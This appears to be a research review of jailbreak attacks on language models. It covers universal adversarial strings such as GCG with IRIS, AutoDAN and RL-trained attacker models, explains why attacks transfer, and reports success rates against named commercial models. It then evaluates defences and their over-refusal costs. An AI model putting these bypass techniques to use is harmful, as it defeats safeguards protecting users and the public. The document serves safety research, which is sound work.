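$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{individual}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(q_i,x_i)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(q_i,x_j)$$

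$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(q_i,x_j)$$

The individual rate measures how often each string works on the request it was made for. The average universal rate is the success rate an attacker would get by picking one string at random and using it for every request. The best universal rate is the success rate of the single most successful string when it is used for every request.

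Suppose there are three requests, each with its own string. The first string works on all three requests, the second on none, and the third only on the second request. The individual rate is then 33%, because only the first string works on its own request. The average universal rate is 44% (four successes out of nine), and the best universal rate is 100%.

The real results followed the same order. GCG's success rate was 34% on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3 with individual strings, and 88% and 18% with its best universal string. The best universal string also transferred much better than the individual strings, raising the success rate from 22% to 82% on Mistral v0.2 and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 improved too but remained fairly low.

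Even the average universal rate exceeded the individual rate, which is odd because a string should work best on the request it was made for. If the search always found the best possible string for each request, no shared string could beat the individual rate on the same model. The search must therefore often fall well short. Huang and colleagues reran it from ten random starting points and found that the strings varied greatly in quality. Some requests also produced significantly better strings than others, in the statistical sense. They also suggest that a fixed opening is a poor goal for the search, which may therefore settle on a string that barely works.

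These results conflict less with those of Meade and colleagues than they first appear to, because an attacker who makes enough strings will probably find one that transfers even if most do not. Huang and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of their strings worked broadly across requests and models. If the true share were 8%, a researcher who tested three strings would have about a 22% chance of including a broadly effective one, while one who tested 50 would have about a 98% chance.

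### What choosing the best of 50 does to the figures

Choosing the most successful string also selects for luck. Suppose each of 50 strings has a true success rate of 20%, and their results are independent. In a test on 50 requests, the highest score would be about 33% on average. On new requests, the winning string would succeed about 20% of the time. The GCG figures above have this problem because Huang and colleagues chose the best string and measured its success on the same 50 requests.

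For the tests on closed models, they chose the string using one set of 50 requests and then tried it on 50 new ones, which removes most of the bias. The result still reflects what an attacker can achieve by making 50 strings and keeping one, which is more than a typical string achieves.

A third way to use the strings is to try all 50 on each request and count a success if any of them works. This gives the highest success rates and requires the most access to the target. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that the judge wrongly counts a success.

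### Strings that target the refusal direction

Huang and colleagues introduced IRIS, a method that builds on the refusal direction. It searches for a string that both makes a particular answer more likely and reduces the source model's activity along that direction. They used Llama 3 as the source model. The table gives individual success rates, so each string was tested only on the request it was made for.

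| Model | GCG | GCG with IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (the source) | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8% | 90% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 44% | 90% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 12% | 82% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 8% |

The gains on Mistral and Vicuna are much too large to be chance, but the rise on Llama 2 is only four requests out of 50. Strings made with IRIS also worked better on three of the targets than on the source model, probably because those targets were easier to attack. The table does not include the rate for unmodified requests, so a model that already answers some of them would appear more vulnerable to transfer than it is.

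Huang and colleagues then tried single strings made on Llama 3 against closed models. For most of these tests, they combined IRIS with AutoDAN, a search method that starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt. They used new requests from AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench.

| Target | AdvBench, best single string | AdvBench, any of 50 | HarmBench, best single string | HarmBench, any of 50 |
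|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | – | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 86% | 56% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 88% | 43% | 71% |
| o1-preview | 48% | 82% | – | – |
| o3-mini | 66% | 78% | – | – |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 90% | 100% | – | – |
| Llama 3, hardened | 46% | – | 25% | 65% |

The test used only 50 AdvBench requests, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 63% to 86% for GPT-4o and about 35% to 61% for o1-preview. Even the lower ends are high for a string that the researchers did not optimize on either model. OpenAI's reasoning models were somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's was not, so training a model to reason was not enough to protect it. Some of o1's protection may also have come from a separate filter, because its interface rejected some prompts before they reached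 the model.

The refusal direction accounts for only part of the success on GPT-4o. AutoDAN succeeded on 56% of the new AdvBench requests without IRIS and 76% with it. IRIS also raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 22%. The gains were larger on GPT-4 (from 14% to 52%) and o3-mini (from 28% to 66%). Another AutoDAN-based method, SCAV, performed about as well as IRIS on GPT-4 and slightly better on GPT-4o when the attacker could try all 50 strings. The main advantage of IRIS was producing one string that worked on many requests.

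The last row of the table concerns a version of Llama 3 retrained with a defence called circuit breakers. On this model, GCG with IRIS succeeded on 74% of the AdvBench requests, and the AutoDAN version succeeded on 46%. The 25% reported for HarmBench also comes from the AutoDAN version, so it should be compared with the 46%. The drop may be due to HarmBench's different requests or to the different judge used to score the responses. Success was also lower on HarmBench for every other model with both results, which suggests that the requests, the judge or both were stricter in general.

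Huang and colleagues think automated judges probably underestimate IRIS's success rate, because some of its strings lead models to answer in a foreign language or in code, where judges miss more of the harm. That would affect comparisons between attacks as well as the absolute rates.

### Attackers that adapt to the target

He and colleagues trained a small language model to play the attacker in a conversation and choose each message based on the target's previous reply, which a fixed string cannot do. The attacker model earned a reward when the target eventually gave a harmful answer. In the full version of the method, it also lost some reward each time the target refused.

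This penalty for refusals raised the average success rate from 81.6% to 85.0% across three open models and three sets of requests. The rate rose in all nine combinations, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. Each attacker in this comparison was tested on the same model it had trained against, so the figures don't measure whether the penalty helps or harms transfer. It could plausibly help, because avoiding refusals is useful against any model, or harm, because an attacker that learns exactly where one model refuses may become too specialized.

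Attackers trained against only one model transferred unevenly to others. One trained against gpt-oss-20B succeeded on 56% of HarmBench requests with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 80% for an attacker trained against Llama itself. This may be because a strategy that suits one model is too blunt or too cautious for another. In successful conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, 80% of the attacker's fifth messages were openly unsafe, compared with 46% for gpt-oss-20B. An attack on Qwen could also still succeed after an early refusal, while one on gpt-oss-20B rarely did.

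Training an attacker against two models largely solved the problem of poor transfer. An attacker trained against gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests with Qwen2.5 7B, a model it had not trained against. This was about the same as the 88% for an attacker trained against Qwen itself. With up to five attempts per request, the two-model attacker succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-4o and 93% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

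These results do not contradict those for IRIS, although both methods discourage refusal. IRIS reduces a signal inside the source model, and Huang and colleagues measured how this affected success on other models. The penalty used by He and colleagues responds to refusals that the target writes, and they tested its effect only on the model the attacker was trained against. IRIS transfers a fixed string, while the trained attacker transfers a way of conducting a conversation, which can change when the new target refuses. A success rate of 97% after five adaptive conversations is therefore not comparable with 76% after one attempt with a fixed string.

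### Why attacks transfer

Angell and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by applying 33 attack techniques to 313 harmful requests. Each model produced ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They used the average of the ten scores to measure a prompt's strength on the source model, and the highest score to judge its success on the target model.

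To measure similarity, the researchers recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If *G<sub>A</sub>* is the set of all these neighbouring pairs in model *A*, and *G<sub>B</sub>* the set in model *B*, the similarity of the two models is

$$m(A,B)\;=\;\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

The numerator is the number of pairs that are neighbours in both models, and the denominator is the number that are neighbours in at least one. If the two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because all the prompts are harmless, the measure should depend little on how either model refuses.

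The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, but no very similar pair showed poor transfer. Similarity predicted transfer better among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form just 15 pairs, three of which consist of closely related Llama models. The researchers also chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

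Models from the same family share training data and methods as well as representations, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause. Angell and colleagues therefore made some source models more similar to their targets by training them on the targets' answers to harmless questions, but not to harmful requests. In the largest pair, Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B and the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from agreeing on about 44 out of 100 neighbours to about 59. Attacks that were strong on the retrained source succeeded more often on the target, and the same happened in the other two pairs.

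This is the best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, but another explanation is possible. The researchers counted only prompts that exceeded a set strength on the source model. They also trained the source on its own refusals to keep it safe. If this made the source stricter, fewer weak prompts would pass the threshold, and the prompts that passed would tend to work better on any target. Training the source on a third model's answers would help separate the two effects.

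Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. Their results are also consistent with models sharing the same gaps. Two models that represent prompts similarly may generalize from their safety examples in similar ways, and so fail to refuse the same unfamiliar inputs. Jailbreaks would then transfer between them because of mismatched generalization, without any additional flaw.

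Transfer may also depend on what the attacker's search tries to achieve. A string that forces one exact opening may rely on how the source model phrases its answers, while a string that only prevents refusal lets the target model answer in its own words. Huang and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the broadly effective strings switch off refusal instead of producing a specific output. Their direct evidence on phrasing is weak. Replacing the stock opening with an answer in Llama 3's own words raised IRIS's success on that model from 50% to 58%, a difference of four requests. Targeting the refusal direction produced a much larger gain, which is better support but also fits other explanations.

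One possible explanation for transfer is that different models have similar mechanisms for refusing, so a string that suppresses the refusal direction in Llama 3 also suppresses the corresponding one in Mistral. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 models they examined. Researchers cannot compare these directions number by number, because each is defined in its own model's activations. A direct test would check whether transferred strings lower the target's refusal signal when they succeed and leave it high when they fail. The success rates that Huang and colleagues report are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

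Llama 2 is a useful case for all three explanations. It shares a pretrained base with Vicuna v1.5, so the two should represent text in similar ways. Yet IRIS strings from Llama 3 succeeded on 82% of requests with Vicuna and only 8% with Llama 2. The most obvious difference is that Llama 2 had much more safety training. Its refusals may also be harder to suppress through a single direction, as Piras and colleagues found when they intervened in its activations. Similar representations may help an attack transfer, but its success still depends heavily on how the new model learned to refuse.

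## Training and filtering against refusal suppression

A developer can change how a model learns to refuse, add instructions to its prompt, or place a separate filter around it. Most published defences address a single weakness, such as the shortage of documents in safety training or the model's dependence on the opening words of its response. Defences also need to avoid over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would stop every attack but be useless. Over-refusal therefore matters as much as the attack success rate, yet several studies did not measure it.

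### Refusal examples for documents

If safety training contains many short questions and few documents, the direct remedy is to add harmful documents and teach the model to refuse them. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, tried this as a follow-up to the experiment in which Llama 2 summarized more documents than it translated. They collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and had a Llama 2 model write a refusal for each one. They then trained models to minimize this loss:

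$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(y_i^{+}\mid x_i^{+})\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_j^{-}\mid a,x_j^{-})$$

In the first sum, *x*<sup>+</sup> is a harmless prompt and *y*<sup>+</sup> a helpful answer. In the second, *a* is a task instruction such as "summarize", *x*<sup>−</sup> is a harmful document and *y*<sup>−</sup> a refusal. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the answers and the refusals. Without the first sum, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The researchers used 20,000 helpful answers and between 10 and 2,000 refusals.

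To test whether refusal spreads to other tasks, two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on refusals for one task and tested on four others, using 100 harmful documents. The table gives the average task process rate on those four tasks, as a percentage.

| Task in the refusal examples | Llama 2, 500 refusals | Llama 2, 2,000 refusals | Llama 1, 500 refusals | Llama 1, 2,000 refusals |
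|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 38.0 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 22.0 |
| Translate | 54.3 | 64.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| Judge the sentiment | 54.8 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 56.8 |
| Correct the capitalization | 59.5 | 65.3 | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| Write the next sentence | 62.3 | 59.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that summarization is the best task to train on. The Llama 2 results support this at every training size of 100 refusals or more. With Llama 1, summarization was the worst choice at 500 refusals and became the best only at 2,000. At that size, the model also refused to summarize 72% of ordinary news articles, which means that much of its apparent protection came from refusing documents in general.

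The comparison also favours summarization, because each average leaves out the task the model trained on. Llama 2 refused summarization least in the earlier experiment, and that task counts against every row of the table except its own. One task in four can move an average by up to 25 percentage points, more than the 16-point gap between summarization and translation for Llama 2.

Training Llama 1 on refusals made it refuse to summarize many news articles. The researchers write that it rejected about 80% of them after training on 500 refusals, but their table shows that the model trained on summarization still summarized 82% at that point and 22% after 1,000. The helpful training examples came from Alpaca, a public dataset of mostly short instructions, so Llama 1 may have learned to treat a long document as a reason to refuse. Llama 2 summarized at least 97% of the articles at every training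 set size.

Spreading the refusals over all five tasks helped with capitalization, the task most resistant to training. After training on 500 capitalization refusals, Llama 2 still corrected the capitals in 75% of the harmful documents. Dividing the 500 refusals among the tasks lowered this to 30%, and the model still summarized 96% of news articles. The same change cut the share of news articles that Llama 1 summarized from 82% to 29%. More varied refusals can therefore close some of the gap between tasks, if the model can also learn which documents are harmless. Whether it should refuse to process all the harmful ones is a separate question.

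### An instruction to check the content

An easier remedy is to tell the model to check a document before working on it. In tests by Chu and colleagues, this instruction sharply reduced translations of hateful texts. Telling the model to skip the check made little difference to most models, but it raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations by 23 percentage points. A user who knows about the check may therefore be able to cancel it, unless the model gives the developer's instructions priority.

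All the texts in this test were hateful, so a model that refused every translation after reading the instruction would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to test such an instruction on harmless documents about violence or prejudice, such as court records and news reports, before relying on it.

### Refusal at any point in the answer

Refusal suppression exploits the fact that a model rarely stops once it has begun to answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models under six kinds of attack. The 8B model refused 480 times and the 70B model 443 times, but for each model, the refusal words appeared after the fifth token in only two of those refusals. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues attribute this to safety data in which the refusal always comes first.

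Their method, DeRTa, trains on a harmful question *q* together with a safe response *r* and a harmful response *r̂*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log p_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term of the loss trains the model to continue with the safe response after seeing the first *k* tokens of the harmful one, where *k* is random. The second term raises the probability of the word "sorry" at every position in the harmful response. A 200-token harmful response therefore provides one example of switching away from the harmful response through the first term and 200 through the second. The loss uses the harmful tokens only as context and never trains the model to write them.

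Yuan and colleagues compared DeRTa with ordinary safety training on 200 harmful questions and labelled the responses by hand. For Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the average score on mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4. Two attacks still succeeded fairly often: disguising the request as a code-completion task (21.5%) and automated rewriting (24%). When the researchers applied DeRTa to Meta's chat version of the model, those rates fell to 5.5% and 2%, but its score on everyday instructions also fell, from 97.8 to 94.3.

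These scores do not measure over-refusal, because the questions did not resemble harmful requests. A model that has learned to write "sorry" after any piece of dangerous text might also stop partway through a legitimate history of chemical weapons. The tests also did not isolate the effect of banning refusal phrases. Such a ban usually covers apologies, so it would discourage the word that DeRTa makes more likely. DeRTa may still work, since it gives the model hundreds of places to stop and the attack has to keep it from stopping at any of them.

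### The same answer to a reworded request

Adding a rule against apologizing to a harmful request does not change the request's purpose. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore such additions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a "clean" prompt that the model refuses with a "wrapped" version, containing added jailbreak text, that it answers. They then train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it did to the clean one. Because the current model generates the target responses, developers do not have to rewrite the training data whenever their rules change.

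With 830 to 1,330 such pairs, the method cut the attack success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on the ClearHarm set. One of the published test prompts combines role play with a ban on the usual refusal openings, so the result covers refusal suppression at least partly.

The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. Averaged over two collections of attacks and two of harmless requests, the trained model complied with 5.7% of attacks and answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. A gentler version, which trains the model's activations to match instead of its words, complied with 38.1% of attacks and answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. The harmless collections contained only 191 prompts, and the 95% intervals for the two answer rates overlap slightly. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers to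 the training data would reduce the over-refusal, but they did not test this.

Copying a fixed set of refusals can also teach a model to recognize the training attacks and little else. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model instead writes its own response to the wrapped prompt at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the clean prompt and scores every token of that response:

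$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)\;-\;\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here *x̃* is the wrapped prompt, *x* is the clean one, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>T</sub> is the frozen copy. Suppose the wrapped prompt leads the model in training to open with "Sure" half the time, and the frozen copy would do so 0.5% of the time. The difference in log probability is then ln 100, or about 4.6, and training makes that opening less likely. If both models gave "Sure" the same probability, the difference would be zero.

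The older and newer methods both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of 100 test attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded about 97% of the time without a defence and at most about 1% of the time against the new method. Against the older method, it succeeded on 12% of requests with Qwen3-4B and 4% with Qwen3-8B. The paper's figures for the older method conflict, since the results section gives an average of 5% over three models and the abstract implies 13%. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

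The newer method did less damage to other abilities. After jailbreak training with the older method, gpt-oss-20B scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. It kept much more of its ability with the newer method. The older method also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

Consistency training is better suited to prompts that ban refusal phrases than to requests involving a harmful document. A developer can delete the ban and see how the model responds to the bare request, but a request to translate a document contains no jailbreak text to delete. Another experiment in the on-policy study suggests a solution. The frozen copy received a relevant safety fact in its prompt, and the model in training learned to mention that fact without seeing it. A developer could likewise give the frozen copy an instruction to check the document and train the model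 to act as if it had read that instruction, though the study did not include this experiment.

### Protection against transferred attacks

Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence on that finding. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and trains them so that the model's activations for 30 harmful prompts become less similar to those of a second, frozen model. Other terms in the loss move harmful prompts towards refusal and keep the activations and outputs for harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

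The tests covered five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and used 2,000 strings that GCG had produced on 20 source models. The attack success rate fell to 1.1% or less on every model, with the largest fall on Mistral, from 36% to about 1%. On 1,320 harmless prompts that look harmful, changes in the refusal rate ranged from −7.7 to +6.2 percentage points. Vicuna did worse on a second collection, refusing 12.8 points more often.

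Over-refusal rates can miss defences that make a model produce gibberish, because a search for refusal phrases would count gibberish as helpful. Circuit breakers, the earlier defence that IRIS partly overcame, also stopped the transferred attacks on Llama 3, but 77% of that model's responses to harmless prompts were gibberish. AnchorRep produced no gibberish in this test.

The evidence that AnchorRep works is stronger than the explanation for it. Greater similarity went with more transfer within model families (rank correlation 0.91), but the correlation between families was negative (−0.34). Without the term that pushes the two models apart, attacks on Mistral still failed, but the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless prompts. The push towards refusal was apparently enough to stop the attacks, and the separation, at the right strength, kept refusal from spreading to harmless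 requests.

Protection was weaker against attackers who had the defended model's weights. Attacks that directly alter the numerical form of the input still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. On Llama 3, the success rate of a method that repeatedly rewrites the request fell only from 50% to 42%.

Some defended models also wrote fluent answers with no usable content, for example by describing an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues call this "hollow compliance" and overruled the automated judge when they found such answers by hand. They describe this check only for the defended models, so the reported fall may be somewhat too large if they did not also check the undefended models. They leave open whether 30 prompts would be enough for a much larger model.

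### Safe answers in place of refusals

OpenAI has changed what it rewards in training. Instead of deciding whether a prompt deserves a refusal, the company scores the safety of the response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward as a product:

$$r = h\times s$$

The helpfulness score *h* and the safety score *s* both run from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, a detailed harmful answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 receives 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safe alternative might receive 0.6. The model therefore learns several safe ways to respond, including refusal.

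This could weaken refusal suppression by easing the conflict that the attack depends on. If the user bans apologies and phrases such as "I can't", a model that can only refuse has to break either the ban or its safety training. A model that can give a harmless general answer can satisfy both. OpenAI did not test this; its evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

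A controlled comparison tested two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other trained to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. Automated grading showed the clearest safety gain from safe-completion training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. On openly malicious requests about crime, safe-completion training did slightly worse, which is the risk of attempting a partial answer.

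The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of those from OpenAI's older o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training.

Safe completion helps less when a model has to translate a harmful document, because a faithful translation cannot leave out the dangerous details. GPT-5.2, from the same series as GPT-5, still often gave harmful responses to Chu and colleagues' document tasks, though OpenAI's rules allow some of these. Other researchers have kept the refusal and tried to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER*, for instance, steers the model's refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

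### Filters around the model

Banning refusal phrases should have little effect on a filter that reads the user's input or the model's output, because the filter does not write the reply. Harmful documents are harder for the filter to detect, particularly when most of the text is harmless.

Chu and colleagues tested four input filters on simulated requests to translate 94 hateful texts. They presented each text alone, then placed it second among three harmless passages of 250 to 350 words each. Finally, they had the filters read the longer input in chunks of at most 300 words. The table gives the percentage of texts for which GPT-5.2 produced a harmful translation despite the filter.

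| Input filter | Hateful text alone | With harmless passages | With harmless passages, read in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3 | 89.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 95.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 75.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The OpenAI service again had an advantage because it had helped select the texts. The results also depend on the model behind the filter. With Llama 2 in place of GPT-5.2, harmful translations never exceeded 10.6%, presumably because Llama 2 refused much of what the filters missed.

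Reading in chunks restores most of the protection but gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless document. If the filter flags 1% of harmless chunks, independently each time, it will flag about 29% of harmless 10,000-word documents, which contain 34 chunks each. The experiment included no harmless documents, so it measured only the benefit of chunking.

An output filter checks the model's response and can catch harm that the input did not reveal. But a translated document is as long as the original, its harmful content is just as diluted, and the filter must also process the new language. Given its accuracy on responses to document tasks, OpenAI's moderation service would make many errors if a company used it alone to block answers. Filters can still help when the model's own refusals fail. When Li and colleagues wrote the opening of Grok 4.1 Fast's response for it, a separate safety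 mechanism returned errors, and the attack succeeded on only 7.3% of AdvBench requests.

### Larger models and stronger safeguards

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that making models larger would not remove the conflict between objectives and could widen the gaps in coverage, because every new ability gives attackers another kind of input to try. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

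Later evidence supports the first part of the argument. Among the open models that Li and colleagues tested, size predicted safety poorly and training mattered more. Alibaba's instruction-following and reasoning versions of two Qwen models differed greatly in safety, even though each pair started from the same base model.

Reasoning looks more promising than size, since the three safest models in the study all reason before answering. However, the study ranked models by their worst results, which often came from attacks that write the start of the response, and reasoning helps most against those attacks. Under the strongest one, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests without reasoning and to none with it. Reasoning helped much less consistently against jailbreaks in the prompt. On Sorry-Bench, the final answers of four models were harmful 10.8% of the time with reasoning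 on and 9.3% with it off. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B was safer in its ordinary version than in its reasoning version.

These results suggest that reasoning gives a model a second chance to refuse, which it uses only if trained to do so. The document experiments showed a similar gap between recognizing harm and acting on it. Matching a safeguard's abilities to the model's would not close that gap, because the models could already recognize the harm. A difference in ability is also not the main obstacle to blocking a plain-English ban on refusal phrases, which even a simple filter can detect.

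The argument for matching safeguards applies better to combined attacks, such as those that put a harmful request into Base64 and also forbid refusal. Wei and colleagues suspected that combinations would be the hardest attacks to defend against, because attackers can create so many of them. Claude v1.3 resisted role play, but for each of the 32 harmful prompts, at least one attack in their study worked on it. Newer defences have been tested against stronger attackers, but mostly one type at a time. AnchorRep was tested against optimized strings and automated rewriting, and on-policy consistency training against rewritten requests and a trained attacker, so it is still unknown how well either would work against the 2023 combinations.
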